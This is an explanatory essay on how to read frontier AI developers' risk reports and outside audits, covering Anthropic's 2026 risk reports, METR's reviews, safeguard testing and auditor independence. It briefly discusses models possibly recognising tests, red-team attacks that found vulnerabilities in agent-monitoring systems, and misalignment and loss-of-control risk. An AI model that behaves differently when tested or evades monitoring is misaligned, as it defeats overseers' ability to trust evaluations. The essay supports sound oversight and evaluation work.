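Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from any of the reports and found that developers had met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partly, including eight fully. No single test came close to that total. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test about laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Much of the shortfall would be easy to fix, since each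 company could copy what another had already done.

The omissions can change how a reader interprets a score. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On one test, the comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version.

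The version of a test mattered for o3 too. OpenAI gave it the Virology Capabilities Test in a form with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's makers later ran both models on the form they recommend, in which a model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's report showed no progress on the test because the easier form had probably saturated. OpenAI could not have flagged the difference, since the makers published their recommendation after the o3 report.

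None of the three developers met the remaining seven criteria. They gave no sample questions, did not fully describe their elicitation, and did not specify which results would have led them to a different conclusion. Anthropic, for example, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or planning. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers print one question with the pathogen's name removed and let an independent party check elicitation details too sensitive to publish.

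Falsification conditions, the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion, matter most for a risk report. If a developer would have called the risk low whatever the scores, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence, so only the scores can inform the reader. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain which combination of results would have raised its overall assessment of risk. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may prefer to weigh evidence as a whole, so they ask only for an indicative list of these conditions, which the developer could revise later with an explanation.

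All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might grade some items differently. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them. The three reports also predate the checklist, so the results describe practice in early 2025 and are a poor guide to today's documents. The researchers' impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time.

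### Results before and after safeguards

One of STREAM's questions is which safeguards were active during a test. Suppose Heron refused in 150 of its 200 attempts. Only the other 50 tested its ability, so the upper bound on its success rate rises from 1.5% to about 6%. The refusals are evidence of how well Heron's safeguards work, but only against people who ask the way the testers did.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should always report test results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards indicate how much harm a model could do if someone bypassed its protections or stole its weights, while tests with safeguards indicate how well those protections work. A developer making an inability argument needs the results without safeguards. One making a safeguards argument needs both, because the results without safeguards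 show what is at stake if the safeguards fail.

They illustrated the point with four already-released models. They estimated the models' ability with chemistry questions harmless enough that the models would answer them. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
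|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Ability scores alone do not distinguish GPT-4o from o1, and compliance rates alone do not distinguish o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro. Bowen and colleagues set limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. They call these limits arbitrary, and the models are long out of date, so the exercise shows a way to read results but does not assess safety. They also had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they want governments' AI security institutes to have that access.

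Test results obtained with safeguards on apply only where the developer runs those safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons assistance had been off in one setting from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, notes that the company had not spotted the gap earlier and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". Testing the filters themselves would not have revealed the gap. A recipient of a risk report needs a list of the places where the model runs and evidence that the safeguards work in each.

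### The February report and its survey

Anthropic's February risk report rated the danger that its models would automate research and development, in AI or in another field where rapid progress could be dangerous. Its argument had three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research in key fields. AI research serves as an early proxy for the others.
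2. This is enough to consider the risk from automated research low for the time being.
3. The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field is therefore very low.

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, so the first step depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its software and tools. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

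METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies this as a significant flaw. An employee who put the chance at 49% and one who put it at 0.1% would have ticked the same box. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which is not very low, the survey results would have been just as reassuring.

A larger sample would not have solved this. If fifteen randomly chosen staff all gave the same answer, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 18% of all staff would answer differently. But that would only establish what most staff believe, which would still be only that the chance is below one half. METR rated the small sample a minor issue.

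Five of the 16 had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and graded this issue minor as well. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the five had misread the question, some of the other eleven may have misread it in the opposite direction, so the follow-up could have biased the survey even if every correction was honest.

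The wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher danger level in or out, and it introduced the key question as one about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Because of its randomised trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity, METR doubts that people can judge such matters accurately even when the wording is neutral. It is especially sceptical of staff estimates of how much a model they have not used for long could improve with better elicitation.

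METR found two gaps in the reasoning that a perfect survey would not have closed. First, Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in other fields. METR thinks it probably would, but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of models with experts in several fields. Second, ruling out full automation does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. Research could speed up enormously if models wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

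### METR's measures and grades

METR judged each major claim on three measures. Adequacy of information is whether the developer explained its evidence clearly and supplied the details it could easily share. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and the developer is realistic about its strength. Agreement is whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from any source.

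A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim but leaves the key conclusion standing. A critical issue is severe enough to make METR disagree with that conclusion. These are the grades for the three steps of Anthropic's argument in the updated version of the review:

| Anthropic's claim | Adequacy of information | Analytical rigour | METR's view |
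|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key fields, and is not very close to it | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Not applicable | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Sufficient | Significant issues | Agrees |

METR accepted the starting point and the conclusion but was unsure of the step between them. To reach the conclusion, it instead relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes, results from an index of model abilities and an analysis of internal use. METR found this material helpful but still needed the outside evidence to agree that the risk was very low. Much of that evidence appeared only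 after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have supported the decision to release it.

A reader who looks only for the word "critical" can misread the grades. Under METR's definitions, a flaw is critical only if it threatens the conclusion. METR found no critical flaws, but it already had independent grounds for believing the conclusion. METR writes that without outside evidence it would have requested much more information and might have called some of the same flaws critical. A regulator using these grades could avoid the problem by grading a document twice, first on its contents alone and then using everything else it knows.

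METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on 27 April 2026. In the original version, METR also found a significant issue with the adequacy of information. Anthropic had written that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined", but one of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

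METR removed this issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence. It also removed a minor issue, that Anthropic had left the word "modest" out of its description of the software improvements in the question. METR recommends that readers use the original version, which covers the report as METR first received it. The corrections made Anthropic's description of the survey more accurate without making the survey stronger evidence.

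For future surveys, METR recommends offering an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also recommends neutral wording, more respondents and details of how long each person had used the model. It suggests tracking metrics that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research and the efficiency of training methods.

### The August report

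Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering models up to 15 July. By then it had changed its threshold for automated AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting the threshold in the framework that took effect in July. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The second is that AI is plausibly responsible for this progress, rather than simply more computing power or other inputs.

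A threshold defined by the pace of progress addresses METR's objection that research could accelerate dramatically without full automation, though METR may not have prompted the change. The change also makes the two risk reports harder to compare. The blogger's commentary says the August rating for automated research is still "low", but with less conviction than before. In February, Anthropic had called the general risk "low for the time being" and the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 "very low". A reader cannot tell whether the rating has changed unless Anthropic defines these words and applies them to the same risk each time.

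Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. The claims behind that rating show how a developer can combine several weak pieces of evidence. Anthropic uses four lines of evidence to conclude that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" from two of them individually, and "somewhat unlikely" from each of the other two.

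Whether they add up depends on how independent they are. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and each line of evidence would bring a reader from even odds to that figure. If all four are independent, the combined odds are:

$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{3}{7} \times \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.011$$

That is a probability of about 1%, which fits "very unlikely". If the four lines largely repeat the same evidence, the probability stays closer to 20%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could weaken several lines of evidence at once, including the tests of current models and the company's experience with earlier ones.

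A reader should also check whether each admitted limitation changes the rating. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic several times concedes versions of his objections but leaves its conclusions unchanged. He also finds it odd that the company leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. If a report leaves out a threat, low ratings for every risk it lists don't show that the model as a whole is low risk.

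### How close to a factor of two

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News coverage, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), repeated this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

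Brinsa also reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". The public wording was compatible with the company's central estimate, but readers would naturally take "not yet" to mean that the company was clearly below the threshold, when the estimate was too uncertain to show whether that was true. A central estimate with a range would have conveyed this in a few words.

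The choice of baseline can matter as much as the uncertainty. Suppose a developer's models gained 10 points a year on an index during a slow period, 12 during the fastest sustained period, and now gain 20. The current rate is twice the slow rate but only 1.67 times the fastest sustained rate. Anthropic's threshold, as Cotra describes it, uses the fastest rate, so a recipient should check that any quoted speed-up uses the same baseline.

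METR had the private version and other unpublished data when it reviewed this section in November. It found that catastrophic risk was low and that the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a developer sets such a threshold to gain time before the risk becomes high. Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

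Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to that assessment or see the unredacted version. She went further, concluding from the published text and Anthropic's framework that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in an amended stock-market prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, on 10 November, it announced in a second amendment that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The framework allows this because it counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

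A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the one in the system card concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Someone who read only the system card would have missed the statement about the company's research, which is the more important of the two.

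METR published its review five days before the announcement, but this does not show that the review caused the announcement. Anthropic had its own data and forecasts, and had been discussing the evidence with METR since August. Evidence of influence would have to come from a record of Anthropic's decision, such as minutes or a draft revised in response to METR's comments.

### Questions to put to a risk report

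A reader short of time can start by finding the evidence that carries the most weight and asking whether the rating would survive without it. In February that would have led straight to the survey. A fuller check would cover these questions:

1. **What does the rating apply to?** Ask for a defined scale and the models, settings and risks it covers. If the threshold has changed since the last report, ask the developer to apply the old one as well.
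2. **How did the developer run the most important tests?** Ask for a sample question, the exact model version and an account of elicitation. If these are too sensitive, ask for confirmation from someone outside the company who has seen them.
3. **Were the safeguards on?** Ask for results with and without them, a count of refusals, and evidence that the safeguards run wherever people use the model.
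4. **What gives the scores meaning?** Ask for human scores on the same version of the test.
5. **What would have changed the conclusion?** Ask for a list of such results, dated before the tests.
6. **How did the developer gather opinions?** Ask for the exact wording, the possible answers, and everyone's first and final responses. If the developer questioned only the worrying answers again, treat the final count with caution.
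7. **Does the evidence support the step to the rating?** Look for a narrower claim standing in for a broader one, such as "cannot fully automate research" for "cannot greatly accelerate it".
8. **Could one fault undermine several pieces of evidence?** Ask which would remain if the model had recognised the tests.
9. **How close is the estimate to the threshold?** Ask for a number, a range and the baseline, especially where the developer writes "not yet".
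10. **Does the private version differ in substance?** A recipient with access to both should compare how confidently the developer states each main conclusion. Other readers can ask whoever has seen both to report any difference that matters.

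## What an outside auditor adds, and on what terms

Few readers of a risk report see the private version, so they have to rely on someone who has, such as an auditor that publishes its findings. How much they learn depends on the standard the auditor applies, its access, the time it is allowed, its payment, its ties to the developer, and who controls the published text.

Developers usually set the terms of an outside audit in individual contracts that outsiders rarely see, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). A developer can therefore shape the timing, scope and publication of an assessment without readers noticing. If an auditor does not disclose its terms, readers have good reason to give its conclusions less weight.

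### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion with very different degrees of certainty. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At higher levels, the auditor has to take less on trust from the company.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides | The system has certain properties, if the company's information is accurate | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
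| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | The company's overall risks and practices are as described, with fewer assumptions about its candour | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, and takes little for granted | The company's claims hold across that range, though serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
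| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, using methods that withstand deception | The company's claims hold, and it did not deceive the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose an auditor examines the claim that an unskilled person cannot use Heron to spread across a network. At AAL-1, it might read the logs of the 200 attempts and repeat a few. It could then conclude that Heron failed under those conditions, provided the logs are genuine. At AAL-2, it might also interview the testers, look for tests the developer left out of its report, and find out whether staff use a stronger version of Heron internally. It would need AAL-4 to rule out that the developer had supplied a deliberately weakened model for the audit.

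The levels measure confidence in the auditor's findings, whatever those findings are. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company's safeguards do not work. A company that advertises its level without the findings tells customers very little about its safety.

Nobody can yet perform the audit a suspicious regulator would most want, one that holds up even when the developer tries to game it. METR acknowledged that its own methods had this limitation after its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report. The limitation is serious if the developer has a strong reason to mislead, but less so if the main danger is honest overconfidence.

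Several of the people who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the demand for audits. But the scale also works against auditors' interests, because they must admit how much they accepted without checking.

### The standard

An auditor checking compliance needs a standard, and under both Illinois's audit law and most voluntary arrangements the obvious candidate is the developer's own safety framework. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded these frameworks against established risk-management practice. The twelve companies it assessed in 2025 scored from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. An audit could therefore find that a company fully complies with its framework even though the framework commits it to little of what SaferAI looks for.

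These scores measure what companies have put in writing. A developer may do more than it promises, and another grader might choose different criteria. But a compliance auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises, so the audit can't hold the developer to a higher standard than those promises set.

Passing a compliance audit is stronger evidence of good risk control when the developer's framework contains specific commitments, even if the auditor works no harder. Suppose a reader starts from even odds that a developer controls severe risks well. If the framework is vague, a careful developer might have a 95% chance of passing and a careless one a 90% chance. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which moves the reader from 50% to 51%. If the commitments are specific, the chances might be 90% and 30%. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves the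 reader from 50% to 75%.

Readers can check for this problem without inside information by trying to describe conduct that would have breached each commitment the auditor examined. Heron's developer could easily breach a promise of 200 attempts but could hardly breach one of "appropriate testing", so a finding that it complied with the vaguer promise adds almost nothing.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go further and assess companies against regulations and the industry's best practices, using criteria the auditors choose themselves. This would stop a company from setting itself an easy test. Such an audit works best where the industry knows what good practice is, as it largely does for protecting passwords. But Cotra notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor assessing the risk that people lose control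 of AI systems has to invent part of the method, so readers need to judge the method as well as the result.

### Access and time

An auditor that sees only what the developer selects may accurately describe a misleading sample. In September 2026, METR (2026) described its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 as a preliminary assessment. Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, and let METR interview one member of its research-intelligence team. METR also had access to the model, including its visible reasoning, for ten business days and ran a few of its own tests.

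Those tests could have exposed a large gap between the model's performance and the scores Anthropic reported. But ten days is a short time to try several harnesses, investigate odd results or find questions missing from the questionnaire. The 212 benchmark scores all came from Anthropic, and a fault in how it ran its tests could have affected many of them, so they were not 212 independent pieces of evidence.

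Short visits are more useful when the auditor is looking for faults. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had carried out a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. Three weeks was enough to establish that both systems had flaws, but finding none in that time would have been weak evidence that the systems were sound.

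A reader therefore needs to know who chose the evidence, which requests the developer refused, whether the auditor could run its own tests, and what dates the findings cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding when any of those assumptions no longer holds. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report on 5 November, but the conclusion about catastrophic risk concerned models from 15 July or earlier. Anyone deciding about a newer model would have needed a separate argument that the conclusion still applied.

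Developers do have reason to be cautious about giving auditors access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Each new auditor is another place where secrets can leak. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise information that the company cannot share directly. The second method is cheap, but the auditor would have to trust the summary.

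### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is the deepest publicly described outside examination of a frontier developer. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or a little over six person-months. That is about 50% more work than the outside review of the Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case took, though those reviewers had access only to published material.

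METR interviewed about 15 members of Anthropic's staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw measurements from training runs and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR statement quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. Brinsa adds that METR limited its own review. It neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, and relied on Anthropic's records of how they had performed.

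Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The published part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Several estimates came out of this index, and they differ considerably:

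| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Main analysis extended to all developers' models | 1.4 |

At a rate of 1.9, Anthropic's models made as much progress in one year as they previously made in nearly two. But the confidence interval allows only for error in each model's score, not for uncertainty about which models to include or how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. METR thought most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. On its own, the index is compatible with both almost no acceleration and a near tripling.

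Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case a comparison across companies understates its progress. Someone who knows how Anthropic produced its older scores might be able to tell which is right.

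METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about the share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to give those polls little weight, because a researcher who prepares an experiment in an hour may still wait days for a training run to finish.

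Inside access clearly improved the evidence in one respect, by adding unreleased models that staff were already using. Anthropic gave METR these models' scores and the dates when most employees could first use them, so METR could place them on the same timeline as the public models. Mowshowitz notes that the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

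Readers cannot check the rest. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR's overall range of roughly 1.3 to 3 is not much narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 from the index alone. METR may therefore have used the redacted evidence less to estimate the speed than to judge what is causing it and what might slow it down. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters a great deal for predicting whether research will accelerate further.

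METR's work probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on the scale of assurance levels. METR saw a lot of private information and looked at the company's research as a whole, as AAL-2 requires, but it covered only one risk and assumed the company's records were accurate.

### Money and friendships

If a developer pays its auditor, the auditor may soften its findings to keep the contract, and the developer can shop for one likely to be lenient. Illinois will let developers pay their auditors but forbid fees that depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues also propose disclosing all financial relationships and using standard terms of engagement to make shopping for a lenient auditor harder.

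Anthropic has both paid and unpaid evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and said when announcing this that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also holds that evaluators should not depend on it financially. Paying Accenture is compatible with this, because a firm of its size would survive losing one client. The firm's other business with the developer is still relevant, since a large contract for other work can matter more than a modest audit fee.

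METR took no money from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It also has other sources of funds, and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before mid-August 2026. This protects it against financial pressure. But an evaluator that specialises in frontier models also depends on companies for access, and other funding doesn't stop a company from withdrawing that access.

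Personal ties between auditors and developers are harder to measure. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who generally count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit.

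Other critics object to the ties that METR and similar groups have outside the laboratories. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for being close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI. Friendship with a developer's staff might lead an evaluator to play down a risk, while a prior belief that AI is dangerous might lead it to exaggerate one. The same people could have both biases, and nobody can assume that the two cancel out.

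Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving between audit work and industry, in either direction. The field is so small that strict rules would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. For now, a regulator may do better to require disclosure and use several evaluators with different backgrounds. If the evaluators agree, friendship or shared ideology is less likely to be the reason.

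The auditor's publication record also helps show how far to trust it. METR has published findings that Anthropic would presumably have preferred not to read, including that the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. If an evaluator never publishes anything unwelcome, either its clients have given it nothing unwelcome to report, it is too lenient, or its clients control what it publishes.

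### Who controls the text

A developer's powers over an auditor's report range from correcting factual errors to preventing publication. Corrections help everyone. A right to redact lets the developer remove evidence but can leave the conclusion unchanged. A right to edit lets the developer change the tone or emphasis. A veto is the most damaging, because readers see only the reports the developer allowed and never learn that others existed.

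METR's work for Anthropic has involved all of the stronger powers in little more than two months:

| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over METR's text | How Anthropic used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores and answers from Anthropic; ten business days with the model | Could review and edit | METR approved the final wording; the edits are not public |
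| Review of the misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication | Redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration, 5 November 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

The acceleration assessment had the mildest term but the most material removed, because METR had seen far more secret material in that review and Anthropic had more to remove. Nothing was removed from the review with the harshest term. Readers therefore cannot judge an arrangement by its terms alone. They also need to know what the auditor saw and how the developer used its powers.

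For the November work, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see roughly where the argument rests on hidden material. But METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed.

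An auditor can separately judge whether redactions are reasonable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared the two versions of the pilot report and found that the redactions were accurately marked and, on balance, justified by the reasons Anthropic had given in public.

A company can also withhold evidence by leaving it out of the report from the start, which a reader checking for redactions would not notice. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions, but the February risk report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate.

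In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

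The companies also worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to a rival. One of the people said the two sides had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone placed at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Either measure would protect secrets, but staff may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is in the room, and an evaluator who has seen only one company has nothing to compare it with.

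A third person, with knowledge of past dealings, told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. In the acceleration assessment, for example, judging whether AI is speeding up research depends partly on how much computing power goes into each stage of training, which is commercially sensitive information.

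In reply, Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports by new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). The companies gave a reason for their control over the audits and did not deny having sought it.

Two days after Reuters published, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-member METR team employee-like access. The team has company equipment and desks, and can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analyses, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The misalignment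 review, which Anthropic could have vetoed, came out five days after the announcement, presumably under an older agreement. New evaluators may not get METR's current terms.

### A trusted verdict or public evidence

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It proposes to make itself accountable by giving evaluators deep access and having them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

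In other industries, investors rely on an accountant's opinion of a company's books without seeing the books. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, defended the November redactions on similar grounds. Brinsa reports that he conceded the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

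An accountant's opinion is useful because accountants have detailed rules for judging a set of books, and a second accountant would usually reach the same view. Cotra argues that AI safety has nothing comparable. Speaking for herself and not for METR, she objects to imprecise claims and says that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She thinks verification will be valuable, but that the greater need now is for much more concrete evidence about the risk and about what companies are doing to manage it.

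Outside investigators would then work more like scientists than inspectors. They would choose a question, such as how often a company's monitoring misses misconduct by its AI agents, devise several ways to answer it, and publish as much of the data as they could. Readers would have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but could reach their own view of what the data meant. Cotra expects three benefits:

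- Companies could learn from each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors.
- Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast development, could take part in writing safety standards.
- Other researchers could judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Publishing an evaluator's data and methods answers much of the worry about its financial and personal ties to the company, because someone without those ties can then spot a biased reading. When only a verdict is published, readers have to know about the ties themselves. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access. Hugging Face hosts AI models and is itself in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation.

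Cotra concedes that trade secrets and limited staff make full transparency impossible. She points to METR's August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for which METR published its methods but not its prompts or code. The November assessment fell further short of full transparency. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

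Cotra wants companies to learn from each other's published work, and publishing a method of monitoring AI agents would probably make everyone safer. Anthropic's strongest reply is that describing what has made its research faster could also speed up competitors, which would be bad for safety if rapid progress is part of the danger. But this argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the removed material would have helped a rival. Someone who has seen the material and does not work for Anthropic could judge that, as METR did for the 2025 report. METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the November redactions without endorsing it.

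Gyges considers the arrangement too weak to count as oversight, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it holds. Embedded evaluators have less power than the supervisors regulators place inside banks, to whom Amodei compared them, because the law backs those supervisors and a bank cannot remove them. METR can advise and publish, but it cannot stop a training run or a release.

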